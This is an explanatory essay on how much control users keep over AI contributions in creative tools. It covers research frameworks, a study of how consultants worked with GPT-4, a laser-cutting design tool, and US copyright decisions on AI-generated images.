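Researchers who design creative tools grade a user's control over the AI's contributions in several ways. The simplest scale runs from no control through limited control to full control. Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, reviewed 62 papers on such systems and found that high user control went with greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. Three of the systems they describe differ a lot in this respect:

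- NOISA follows an improvising musician and adds melodies when it detects that the musician's engagement is dropping. The musician has little say over when it joins in.
- Lode Encoder generates complete levels for a video game. Designers can "paint" pieces of these into a level of their own, but they have no ordinary editing tools, so their control is limited.
- Cobbie is a robot that sketches on paper. It draws only when the user hands it the pen, and only in the area the user has chosen.

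Singh and colleagues describe Cobbie's user as having full control, but that control covers when and where the robot draws. Its drawings are meant to push the user's thinking in a new direction. Users can be surprised by a contribution and still have full control over whether to use it. Lode Encoder's designers, by contrast, deliberately removed some of the user's freedom to encourage people to try layouts they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

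A single scale can't express such differences. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025), a framework based on 172 papers, splits control into three dimensions. Each runs from full human control to full AI control, with shared control in the middle.

| Dimension | What it means | Example of human control | Example of AI control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Choosing one's own creative actions | The AI adds the red boat the painter asked for | The AI decides what to add |
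| Initiative | Contributing without being asked | The AI waits for a request | The AI starts sketching by itself |
| Authority | Making decisions and directing the process | The painter decides what stays | The AI decides when the picture is finished |

Initiative and autonomy can vary separately. Issak and colleagues give the example of a drawing program that keeps offering ideas, which the artist may accept, change or ignore. The AI has the initiative, while the artist keeps the autonomy. In a storytelling program that takes a theme from the user and then writes the whole story without letting the user adjust it, the user has the initiative and the AI has the autonomy.

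The approval-only students in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment kept their authority, because they could reject anything, but had very little autonomy. They had the worst results of the three groups on quality, variety and ownership. Many human-in-the-loop arrangements provide only a final veto, which does little to protect the person's creative freedom.

*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) distinguishes agency, forming an intention and directing the work towards it, from control, the practical means of carrying it out. The students who planned their stories but couldn't make ChatGPT follow the plan exactly had more agency than control. Judging by their satisfaction, agency may matter more to people than control.

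None of these scales measures how unexpected the AI's contributions are, which developers can adjust separately. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) summarizes an earlier experiment in which more random suggestions brought in more novelty, while less random ones fitted better with what the writer had already written. If the writer is free to ignore suggestions, raising the temperature gives the system more freedom without taking any from the writer, though the writer will lose some time because more of the suggestions will be useless.

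How much freedom to give the system can also depend on whether its mistakes are easy to undo. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FabDreamer*, applied this idea to layered pictures that a laser cuts out of wood. Their software divides the process into three stages:

1. The AI takes the lead in separating a picture into layers, because the user can simply ask for a different separation if it is wrong. It proposes the layers in words and waits for confirmation.
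2. The user leads the creative editing, and the AI helps only when asked.
3. Before cutting, the AI points out problems such as pieces that would fall out or parts too thin to survive. The user decides what to do about each one, since nobody can reverse a cut.

An earlier prototype had separated the layers automatically in one pass. All ten beginners who tried it made a design that survived cutting, in about 25 minutes, but they could not step in when the AI misread a picture. The studies were small, with 13 participants for the prototype and six for the later version, so they are better evidence that the staged design is usable than that it is the best one. The principle is sensible for creative work in general. The system can have a lot of freedom while the work is still a sketch, when strange suggestions are easy to discard and surprises are most useful.

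### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

People who are free to choose how they work with AI do so in very different ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on the same business problem. Each had to recommend a brand to invest in and write a persuasive memo to the chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 of the consultants' exchanges with the model and sorted the consultants into three groups.

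| Group | Share | Who decides what to do | Who decides how | Skills gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | The consultant | Largely the AI | Working with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | The consultant | The consultant | The subject of the task |
| Self-automators | 27% | The AI | The AI | Neither |

Cyborgs used AI for every part of the task, going back and forth with it constantly, while centaurs used it selectively. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Self-automators pasted in all the data, often in a single prompt, and took what came back. Of these, 44%, or about one in eight of all the consultants, handed in the AI's answer unchanged.

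Centaurs were the most likely to recommend the right brand. Both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, then accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer. Their deep involvement throughout would look like strong oversight on most measures, but it didn't reliably catch errors.

Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur style where accuracy matters most and the cyborg style for creative exploration. The advice is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it because the consultants chose their own style. Those who knew more about the subject may have been both more accurate and more inclined to do the analysis themselves. There were also only about 34 centaurs. A better test would assign the styles at random, as Hosanagar and Ahn did with their students.

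The findings about skill need similar caution. One task is a very short time to gain expertise, let alone lose it. The self-automators failed to learn something, whereas Bainbridge described operators whose skills declined once they stopped practising. Still, someone who self-automates every day for five years will miss a lot of practice. A company couldn't detect the habit from approval rates, because a cyborg who accepts the tenth version and a self-automator who accepts the first both click "accept".

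### When copyright requires a human author

Copyright protection in the United States depends on whether a person contributed enough to count as an author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had listed a machine as its only author. The court reasoned that the Copyright Act is written for authors who can own property, have lifespans and can sign documents. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author himself.

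The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report on copyrightability. Copyright protects expression, such as particular words, lines and colours, but not ideas, so the Office asks whether a person determined the expression. It does not set a required percentage of human input.

| What the person does | What copyright can cover |
|---|---|
| Writes prompts and nothing else | None of the output |
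| Gives the AI a drawing that remains visible in the result | The visible parts of the drawing |
| Writes a comic and arranges AI images in it | The text and the arrangement, but not the images |
| Edits an AI image or text | The edits, if they are creative enough |

The Office illustrates the problem with prompts using one for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long and detailed but didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the system chose them. It also added a human hand that the prompt hadn't requested. In the Office's view, the user is like a client instructing an artist. With current tools, prompts alone don't give the user enough control over the result to count as its author.

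Entering more prompts doesn't strengthen a claim to copyright in AI-generated material. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, but the US Copyright Office refused to register the parts that the AI system Midjourney generated. The Office compares repeated prompting to rolling the dice again, and effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright under American law. But in 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made through dozens of AI edits to areas that the artist selected. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

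In the experiments, students who planned a story and let AI write it produced the most varied AI-assisted stories and were among the best on quality. Under the American copyright test, though, they might own little more than their outlines, because a plot idea isn't protected. A translator who post-edits machine output can claim only the changes. A fact-check that exempts an AI-written article from the EU's labelling rule doesn't make the editor its author under that test.

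Critics of the Office's position often compare AI with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that copyright protected a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. Today copyright usually protects a casual snapshot too, although the camera determines most of the detail. A person who spends days steering an AI system towards a particular image may well make more creative choices than someone who takes a snapshot.

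Critics also point out that artists have always used chance. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land. The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, layers and placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. But an American appeals court suggested in 1951 that an artist who makes an accidental mark and decides to keep it can claim it as their own. It isn't obvious why someone who picks the best of 600 images should have a weaker claim. The Beijing Internet Court was more generous in 2023, when it recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because of the user's choice of prompts and settings.

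The Office has the better argument where the prompt is short. Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and a person who could own a million images by typing a million one-line prompts would mostly be stopping others from using similar ones. The argument is weaker for a case like Allen's. Running the final prompt and settings ten times would help test a user's claim to have controlled the image. If the ten images had little in common beyond their subject, the prompt evidently didn't determine the composition. If they were nearly the same, it would be hard to argue that the user had no control. The test wouldn't settle whether picking the best image is a creative act, and a rule that ignores selection gives people a reason to make token edits or not disclose that they used AI.
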